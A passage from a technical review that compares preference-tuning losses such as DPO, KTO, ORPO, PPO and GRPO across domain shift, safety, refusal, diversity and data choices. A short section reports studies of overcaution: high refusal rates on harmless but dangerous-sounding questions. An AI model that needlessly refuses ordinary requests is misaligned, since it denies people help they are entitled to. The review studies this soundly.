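For factuality, the judge decided whether an answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, again at temperature 1.0.

| Training | AlpacaFarm (familiar) | AlpacaEval (new) | Sequential instructions (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 |
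| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 |

DPO and KTO lead ORPO by 4 to 5 points on both new datasets. However, DPO's lead on AlpacaEval disappeared when the models sampled at temperature 0.1, which makes them choose the most probable token nearly every time. ORPO then scored 64.2% and DPO 63.4%. On sequential instructions, which ask for several things in a row, DPO stayed more than 5 points ahead.

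Part of DPO and KTO's lead in factuality may come from length, because completeness counts towards the score and a longer answer has more room to be complete. On AlpacaFarm, the judge rated 62% of ORPO's answers at least as concise as the reference, but only 43% of DPO's and 40% of KTO's. In a fourth test, Janiak and colleagues had the models summarise Reddit posts and used a specialised classifier to detect unsupported claims. All four methods were about equally concise here, and each method's pass rate was between 80.5% and 81.2%. This doesn't disprove the factual advantage of DPO and KTO, because summarising is a different skill from following instructions, but it makes length a plausible explanation.

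The paper's measure of generalisation can mislead. It subtracts a model's score on new data from its score on familiar data, so a small or negative gap counts as good. By this measure, DPO and KTO are exceptionally good at keeping summaries concise, but only because their summaries of the familiar data were so long-winded. On new data, their conciseness scores are within a point of the other models' scores.

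### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) relies heavily on the same measure. The study used newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and three pairs of domains. Models trained on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts were tested on news articles, those trained on answers to engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and those trained on responses to questions about cybercrime were tested on questions about violence.

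Karouzos and colleagues combined each loss with several ways of adapting to the new domain. In one, the model went through SFT on human-written examples from the new domain before it learned preferences from the old one. In another, which they call pseudo-labelling, a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote answers for the new domain. Each preference pair then used the large model's answer as the preferred one and the dataset's original answer as the rejected one.

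The table gives results for summarisation with Llama. Each cell has two win rates against human-written summaries, the first on Reddit posts and the second on news articles, with GPT-5-nano as judge.

| Data for SFT, then for preferences | SFT only (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Reddit | 59.6 / 36.1 | 89.9 / 58.1 | 81.1 / 51.1 | 61.0 / 35.3 |
| Reddit and news, Reddit | 61.6 / 57.3 | 87.7 / 68.5 | 60.9 / 55.4 | 60.8 / 57.0 |
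| News, Reddit | 66.2 / 54.9 | 67.8 / 56.8 | 65.1 / 56.4 | 65.0 / 57.1 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, the same | 95.7 / 83.4 | 95.8 / 78.5 | 95.4 / 83.0 | 96.8 / 82.4 |

With only Reddit training data, DPO's win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit. The drop was only 4 points for the model trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, another reinforcement learning method). Karouzos and colleagues conclude that models trained with offline losses specialise too much in their training domain and that GRPO prevents this. But GRPO's win rate on news was 58.8%, less than a point above DPO's. DPO's gap was larger because it scored much higher on Reddit.

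They also conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the loss. Pseudo-labelling does have a larger effect than any change of loss in the table, raising ORPO's news score by 47 points and DPO's by 20. The comparison is less clear without the large model. Over the first three rows, DPO's news score varies by 12 points, KTO's by 5 and ORPO's by 22. Scores differ between losses by up to 23 points in the first row and 13 in the second.

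The three losses in the third row give almost identical results on news, but this is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because none of them moved the model more than about 2 points from SFT in either domain. On OLMo, the same recipe with DPO reached 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news.

Tuning was unequal here as well. Karouzos and colleagues used one setting for each loss, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO and $8\times10^{-7}$ for KTO. KTO's rate was about a twelfth of DPO's, although KTO's inventors found that it usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. ORPO's results stay close to those of SFT throughout, as one would expect with the preference term weighted at only 0.1.

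The design also favours pseudo-labelling, because the model is trained to prefer the large model's summaries to human ones and then tested on whether its own summaries beat the human ones. GPT-5-nano chose the large model's news summaries over the originals in 96.5% of sampled cases, so a student that copies the large model's style should win easily. The choice of domain still matters more than this general advantage. DPO on the large model's summaries of Reddit posts raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%, while DPO on its summaries of news articles raised it to 78.5%. Using only a tenth of the news data raised it to 77.1%.

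Karouzos and colleagues tested how much the judge's instructions matter on the cooking questions. Models trained on engineering questions tended to explain cooking in terms of heat and fat management, and the standard judge did not penalise this. In a second version, the researchers also instructed the judge to consider whether the answer suited a cooking forum.

| Training of Llama, by data | Standard judge (%) | Judge that considers the domain (%) |
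|---|---|---|
| SFT, engineering | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, engineering | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| SFT, pseudo-labelled cooking | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled cooking | 75.5 | 79.0 |

Changing the instructions moved DPO's scores by 3 to 4 points, more than the difference between SFT and DPO under either judge. Human annotators agreed with the standard judge on 62% to 80% of these questions, about as often as they agreed with one another. Small differences in win rate are therefore weak evidence of which loss transfers better.

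### Safety across categories of harm

The safety test used OpenAI's moderation system instead of a judge that compares answers. The score is the percentage of responses that the system did not flag, so evasive or meaningless responses count as safe and needless refusals go undetected.

KTO had the best score on violence among the runs without pseudo-labelling. When OLMo learned cybercrime preferences with no SFT stage, KTO scored 76.5% and DPO 58.1%. KTO lost this advantage when SFT came first. DPO scored 65.7% and KTO 65.0% after SFT on both categories of harm, and DPO scored 60.8% and KTO 59.3% after SFT on violence alone. In the original KTO experiments, KTO's advantage over DPO also appeared mainly without SFT.

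The choice of loss made the largest difference in the study when models were trained on pseudo-labelled data. SFT on the large model's safe responses brought OLMo to 95.6% on violence. A further stage of KTO or ORPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs left it at about 96%, but DPO lowered it to 63.1%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrastive objective overwrote what the model had learned in SFT. KTO also contrasts good answers with bad ones, so this can't be the full explanation. Likelihood displacement is one possibility, since KTO's low learning rate would have limited it and ORPO's SFT term would have counteracted it. Llama stayed above 95% with all three losses, so DPO does not always cause this drop.

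### Refusing questions that an image can't answer

A model may also refuse because it lacks the evidence to answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models to decline questions that the image can't settle. They used 10,000 training examples and tested the models on 900 questions about images not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of questions each model declined.

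| Model | Untrained (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | ORPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

ORPO was the weakest loss at refusing harmful requests in the LLaMA-7B experiment, but it is the strongest preference loss here. In both experiments it behaves much like SFT. Imitating refusals seems to work well when the test questions resemble the training questions, as they do here, and less well when they come from elsewhere. DPO's results differ too much between two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to support a general ranking of DPO against the other losses.

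High refusal rates also include some poor answers. Up to 33% of ORPO's responses on the smallest model, and 24% of DPO's on Qwen, combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. None of the models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but such requests are easy to recognise as answerable. Prompting alone also had a substantial effect. When told to decline if the evidence was insufficient, the untrained InternVL3-8B declined 65.4% of the questions, twice as many as the DPO model did without that instruction.

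Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in the OR-Bench benchmark, are a harder test for needless refusals. *CompassDPO* (2026) found high refusal rates on these questions after safety training of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO and two variants, Dr.DPO and the paper's own method. The rate was lowest with DPO and highest with Dr.DPO.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer a theoretical reason why the choice of loss might affect safety. They argue that each loss in effect estimates a distance between the distributions of safe and unsafe answers, and that some losses therefore separate safe from harmful prompts more clearly inside the model. Models with greater separation were also more resistant to jailbreaks. They also recommend replacing ordinary preference pairs with examples of when to comply and when to refuse.

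### Variety among a model's answers

A model that always gives its best answer may suit a developer who wants reliable summaries, but not one who wants story ideas. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each news article. They converted each summary into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average similarity between vectors from 1, so identical summaries score 0.

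| Data for SFT, then for preferences | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news, Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| News, Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, the same | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

DPO reduced variety most in the two settings where it also raised the win rate most. When trained on Reddit data alone, KTO kept more variety than DPO, but its news win rate was 7 points lower. Its low learning rate may account for both results. Pseudo-labelling removed nearly all the variety even under SFT, so this collapse came from the data rather than the contrastive losses. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed the large model's usual pattern of opening with "The article discusses" and continuing with what the author argues or advises, compared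 with 0.2% of human summaries.

Differences were smaller in the LLaMA-7B experiment. On AlpacaFarm at temperature 1.0, a similar measure was 0.26 for SFT and ORPO, 0.25 for DPO and 0.22 for KTO. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduced DPO's score to 0.07, a far larger change than any change of loss produced.

Some losses are designed to preserve variety by changing the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers 50% of the time each, and the trained model gives only the first. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is then only 0.69. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite, because the trained model never gives an answer that the reference model gives. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites experiments in which the usual penalty gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while the forward version gave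 the most variety but somewhat lower accuracy. The forward-KL score also lowered mathematics results in the tuned comparison of eight losses.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a gentler option, which splits the usual penalty into two parts. One part is the entropy of the trained model, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The other is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable its answers are under the reference model. If $a$ is the weight on entropy and $b$ the weight on cross-entropy, the ideal model becomes

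$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{b/a}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{a}\Big)$$

Setting both weights to $\beta$ gives the solution from which DPO is derived. Raising $a$ alone spreads the probability more evenly across answers. In the two-answer example from DPO's derivation, with rewards of 1 and 0, raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the better answer's probability from above 99.99% to 88%.

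### Confidence and correctness

The same sharpening can make a model overconfident. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 60%, about 60% of them are correct. SFT encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that DPO instead fits the probability that one answer beats another, and so pushes the probability of the preferred answer too high. If training multiplies the odds of a 60% answer by 10, the model gives it 94%, even if the answer is no more likely to be right.

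This argument also applies to IPO, KTO and SimPO, since they train a contrast rather than the frequency of correct answers. IPO's target margin should limit the effect, and a small $\beta$ should worsen it. Testing these predictions from the formulas would require measuring calibration for each loss at equal KL divergence from the same starting model.

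## How much data and sampling change compared with the loss

When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise ones finished within about 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. Whether that difference is small depends on how much other changes affect scores. Model size can have a much larger effect, about 50 points on GSM8K by Li's estimate, but developers usually have to choose it early. Later choices include the preference pairs, the training settings and whether the model learns from fixed answers or its own.

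### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure these effects side by side in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their overall score averages six categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks.

The SFT model scored 56.8. DPO on 14 public datasets gave scores from 51.5 to 61.0. The highest score came from UltraFeedback, with labels that average separate ratings for different aspects of an answer. Labels based on a single overall rating of each answer gave 60.3. The two lowest scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on models' answers. The drop was mostly in safety, which fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. The other 12 datasets gave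 scores from 56.2 to 61.0.

The number of pairs mattered less than their source. About 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer did about as well as 159,000 from Anthropic's dialogue data (58.0 and 58.1). Cutting the StackExchange dataset from 500,000 pairs to about 61,000 lowered the score by 1.1 points.

Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, training PPO's reward model on the same pairs. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.2. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where it led DPO by 12.1 points. On each of the other four datasets, the two safety scores were within a point of each other.

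Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's GSM8K score from 53% to 58%, but its overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, but most of that improvement did not carry over to the model trained with PPO. The choice of training prompts mattered for narrow goals. Training on GSM8K's own questions brought the GSM8K score to 62%, while adding more mathematics and coding prompts to a general set lowered the overall score by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

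Ivison and colleagues rank data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The spread over 14 datasets is bound to be wider than the gap between two algorithms, but data still comes first in a fairer comparison: two of the 14 datasets picked at random differ by 2.5 points on average, over three times PPO's lead. The rest of the order is less secure. On a model based on Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts cut the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9, far more than the algorithm changed it. (The paper's text also has DPO beating PPO on this model, but the published scores are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 or 65.8 for PPO, depending on the reward model.)

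### Five datasets with the same training settings

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared datasets on newer models. They trained eight SFT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five public datasets, keeping the training settings constant, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. They used DPO throughout, including on the dataset called ORPO. The table gives percentages for two of the models, followed by the Llama model's scores on a coding test and a science test.

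| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Qwen 2.5 7B, mean | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
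| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 |

Across the eight models, the best and worst of the five public datasets were 1.9 to 5.2 points apart in average score. The trade-offs between individual scores were larger. On Llama, the coding pairs raised the coding score by nearly 13 points and lowered the science score by about 10.

These gaps don't measure quality alone, because the datasets also differ in size. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and the ORPO dataset about 40,000. Over the same number of passes through the data, a model trained on TuluDPO gets nearly seven times as many updates.

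Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by selecting 190,000 pairs from all five datasets, using automatic ratings of the prompts and answers. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but beat it on every model, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. However, the first version, with 170,000 pairs, led TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama. Djuhera and colleagues then identified the lagging benchmarks and added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, followed by 3,000 on general questions and reasoning. Since they scored the final mixture on the same benchmarks, part of its lead may come from fitting the data to the tests. The last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the total, raised 13 of Llama's 14 scores. This effect is surprisingly broad and may partly reflect variation between runs.

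### Better chosen answers, worse rejected ones

A preference dataset can be good because its chosen answers are good or because its rejected answers are bad in a way that helps training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested these two effects separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3 on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers. Each percentage is an average of three runs.

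| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |

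Improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected answer was always the worst. But changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points when the chosen answer was always the best.

Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap within the pair, so Pan and colleagues then tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons that kept the gap roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added 0.8 and 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the chosen answer matters more for chat scores. The finding does not carry over to mathematics, since GSM8K scores vary by 1.8 points whichever answer in the pair changes.

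Pan and colleagues' claim that the chosen answers set a ceiling on what the model can learn is too strong. Training on even the low-quality chosen answers doubled the SFT model's score on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues had also improved the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on answers from much smaller models.

Training against rejected answers added little on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answers were this good. SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8%, compared with 36.5% for DPO using the worst answers as the rejected ones. DPO's lead was larger on TruthfulQA (5.1 points) and on a test of following instructions (3.3 points).

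Pan and colleagues also kept the best answers as the chosen ones but sampled the rejected answers from the model during training. In theory this should resemble SFT. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so at the start of training the push away from the model's own answers averages to zero, leaving only the pull towards the chosen answers, as in SFT. This version scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.8 points above SFT, and the two were within a point of each other on the other four benchmarks.

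Mixing in 10% of data whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and using 20% did no better. That 4.9-point gain is larger than any Pan and colleagues got by changing the quality of the rejected answers, so the source of those answers matters. The gain was only 1.9 points when the chosen answers were low-quality.

### A sweep over seventeen algorithms

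Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, report the largest search, with more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They usually give the number of algorithms as 17, but their results table lists 18. For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of an algorithm-specific setting. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared answers from each algorithm's best version with the SFT model's answers on 200 prompts. The table here covers eight of the algorithms.

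| Algorithm | Type | Win rate on TL;DR summaries (%) | Win rate on Anthropic's dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference loss | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | preference loss | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | preference loss | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | preference loss | 48 | 52 |
| GRPO | reinforcement learning | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | reinforcement learning | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | reinforcement learning | 58 | 59 |
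| DQN | reinforcement learning | 35 | 42 |

According to Spangher and colleagues, the consistent leaders were IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods) and best-of-N (training on the best of several sampled answers). But IPO barely beat the SFT model on the dialogues, so it hardly fits that description.

The win rates of the seven preference losses in the study span 21 points on each task, a wider range than in any of the tuned comparisons of offline losses. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the whole spread. The judge is a bigger source of doubt, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%.

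Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, but they do not describe KTO or SLiC as doing so. DPO's lead over those two may therefore come from the new data rather than the loss. In the offline experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, DPO and SLiC's hinge loss performed similarly on the same summarisation data.

The sweep also can't show how much tuning helped, because Spangher and colleagues list the best settings for each algorithm but not the scores for the other settings. DPO did best at the lowest learning rate on every task, so its best rate may be below the range tested. The *Tulu 3* team's six runs with length-normalised DPO give a better measure of how much settings can matter. Their scores spanned 10.5 points, though on a different set of benchmarks.

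### One loss with fixed and fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the same loss, IPO, for offline and online training of T5 models with 770 million parameters. Offline training used a fixed set of labelled pairs. Online training sampled both answers from the current model, and a preference model trained on the same labelled pairs chose the winner. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results.

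At equal KL divergence, online training generally produced a better model than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The gap was widest for summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Tuning doesn't explain the advantage, since Tang and colleagues used a single configuration online but tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline. However, online training needs more compute to reach the same KL, because it also requires a preference model and sampling.

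The result is puzzling because the preference model had learned from the same pairs that the offline runs used. One explanation is that online training sees a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little except on one chat dataset. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and light shuffling did no harm, so the answers need to be close to what the model would currently write but need not be exactly up to date.

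Better answers didn't close the gap either. Offline training on pairs sampled from the finished online models, which wrote far better answers than the SFT model, improved the SFT model only slightly. Both answers in a pair came from an equally strong model, so the rejected answers improved along with the chosen ones, which would explain the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues. Data close to what the starting model would write did help offline training, which fits the benefit Pan and colleagues got from a small share of the model's own answers.

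The offline models picked the preferred answer from pairs in the dataset 60–70% of the time, while the online models did so less than half the time but still wrote better answers. A new loss that fits the fixed pairs more closely is therefore unlikely to make up for the lack of online samples. Tang and colleagues also report that the gap between online and offline models persisted with a non-contrastive loss and with larger models.

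### When RLHF and DPO have different optima

The derivation of DPO showed that it shares an optimum with RLHF, assuming the models can represent the true reward and the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when they can't. The analysis assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it measures success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

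| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may fall short |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF finds the best policy available, DPO may fall short | either can do better |

A weak reward model hurts RLHF because the second stage, policy training, can't use anything the reward model failed to learn from the preference pairs. DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model.

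A limited language model hurts DPO for a different reason. Such a model has to get some preferences wrong, and under DPO, which ones it gets wrong depends on how often they occur in the training pairs. RLHF's second stage instead weights errors by how much they reduce the reward on answers the model itself generates. Online DPO does not always fix this, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it ends no better than offline DPO. If the reward model and the language model are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

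Shi and colleagues think that the language model usually has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a language model choosing its first token has to allow for every way the answer might continue. They prove a version of this for answers of two tokens, where the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the squared error of the learned reward is

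$$\text{reward model: about } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least about } \frac{d}{n}$$

For $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large. But the reward model's figure assumes an estimator limited to a fixed number of features, which is generally impractical to compute when there are many features. A practical estimator has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a separate reward model can learn from fewer pairs, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model will do so.

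Their experiments used GPT-2-large with three seeds. RLHF beat online DPO when half the language model's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, but online DPO won when the reward model was weakened and every layer of the language model was trainable. PPO's lead in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues is consistent with having a good reward model, but PPO also trained on fresh answers, so we can't attribute its lead to the reward model alone. Replacing DPO with IPO changes neither the fixed set of training answers nor what the language model can represent.

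### The effects on their own scales

| What changed | Model and source | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, among four tuned pairwise losses | Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | about 1.5 points |
| Loss, among all eight tuned losses | the same | the same | 7.5 points |
| Dataset, best against worst of 14 | Tülu 2 13B, Ivison and colleagues | mean of six categories | 9.5 points |
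| PPO instead of DPO | the same | the same | 0.7 points on average |
| Dataset, best against worst of five | eight models, Djuhera and colleagues | mean of 14 benchmarks | 1.9 to 5.2 points |
| Chosen answers, best against low | Tülu 3 8B, Pan and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.7 points |
| Rejected answers, worst against high | the same | the same | 2.9 points |
| 10% of data with the model's own rejected answers | the same | the same | 4.9 points |
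| Algorithm, among seven preference losses | Gemma 2B, Spangher and colleagues | win rate against SFT on TL;DR | 21 points |
| Online instead of offline IPO | T5 770M, Tang and colleagues | win rate at equal KL | higher peak on four tasks, shown only as curves |

The rows can't be ranked by their last column because they use different measures, such as win rate against an SFT model and average accuracy. Each difference also depends on how many options the researchers tried and how extreme those options were. For example, Pan and colleagues deliberately built a dataset with poor chosen answers, which few developers would do. The AlpacaEval 2 rows are the most comparable, since they all involve Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback prompts, but their SFT stages, answers and tuning differ.

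The effect of one change also depends on the others. Using the model's own rejected answers added 4.9 points when they were paired with the best chosen answers, but 1.9 when they were paired with the low-quality ones.
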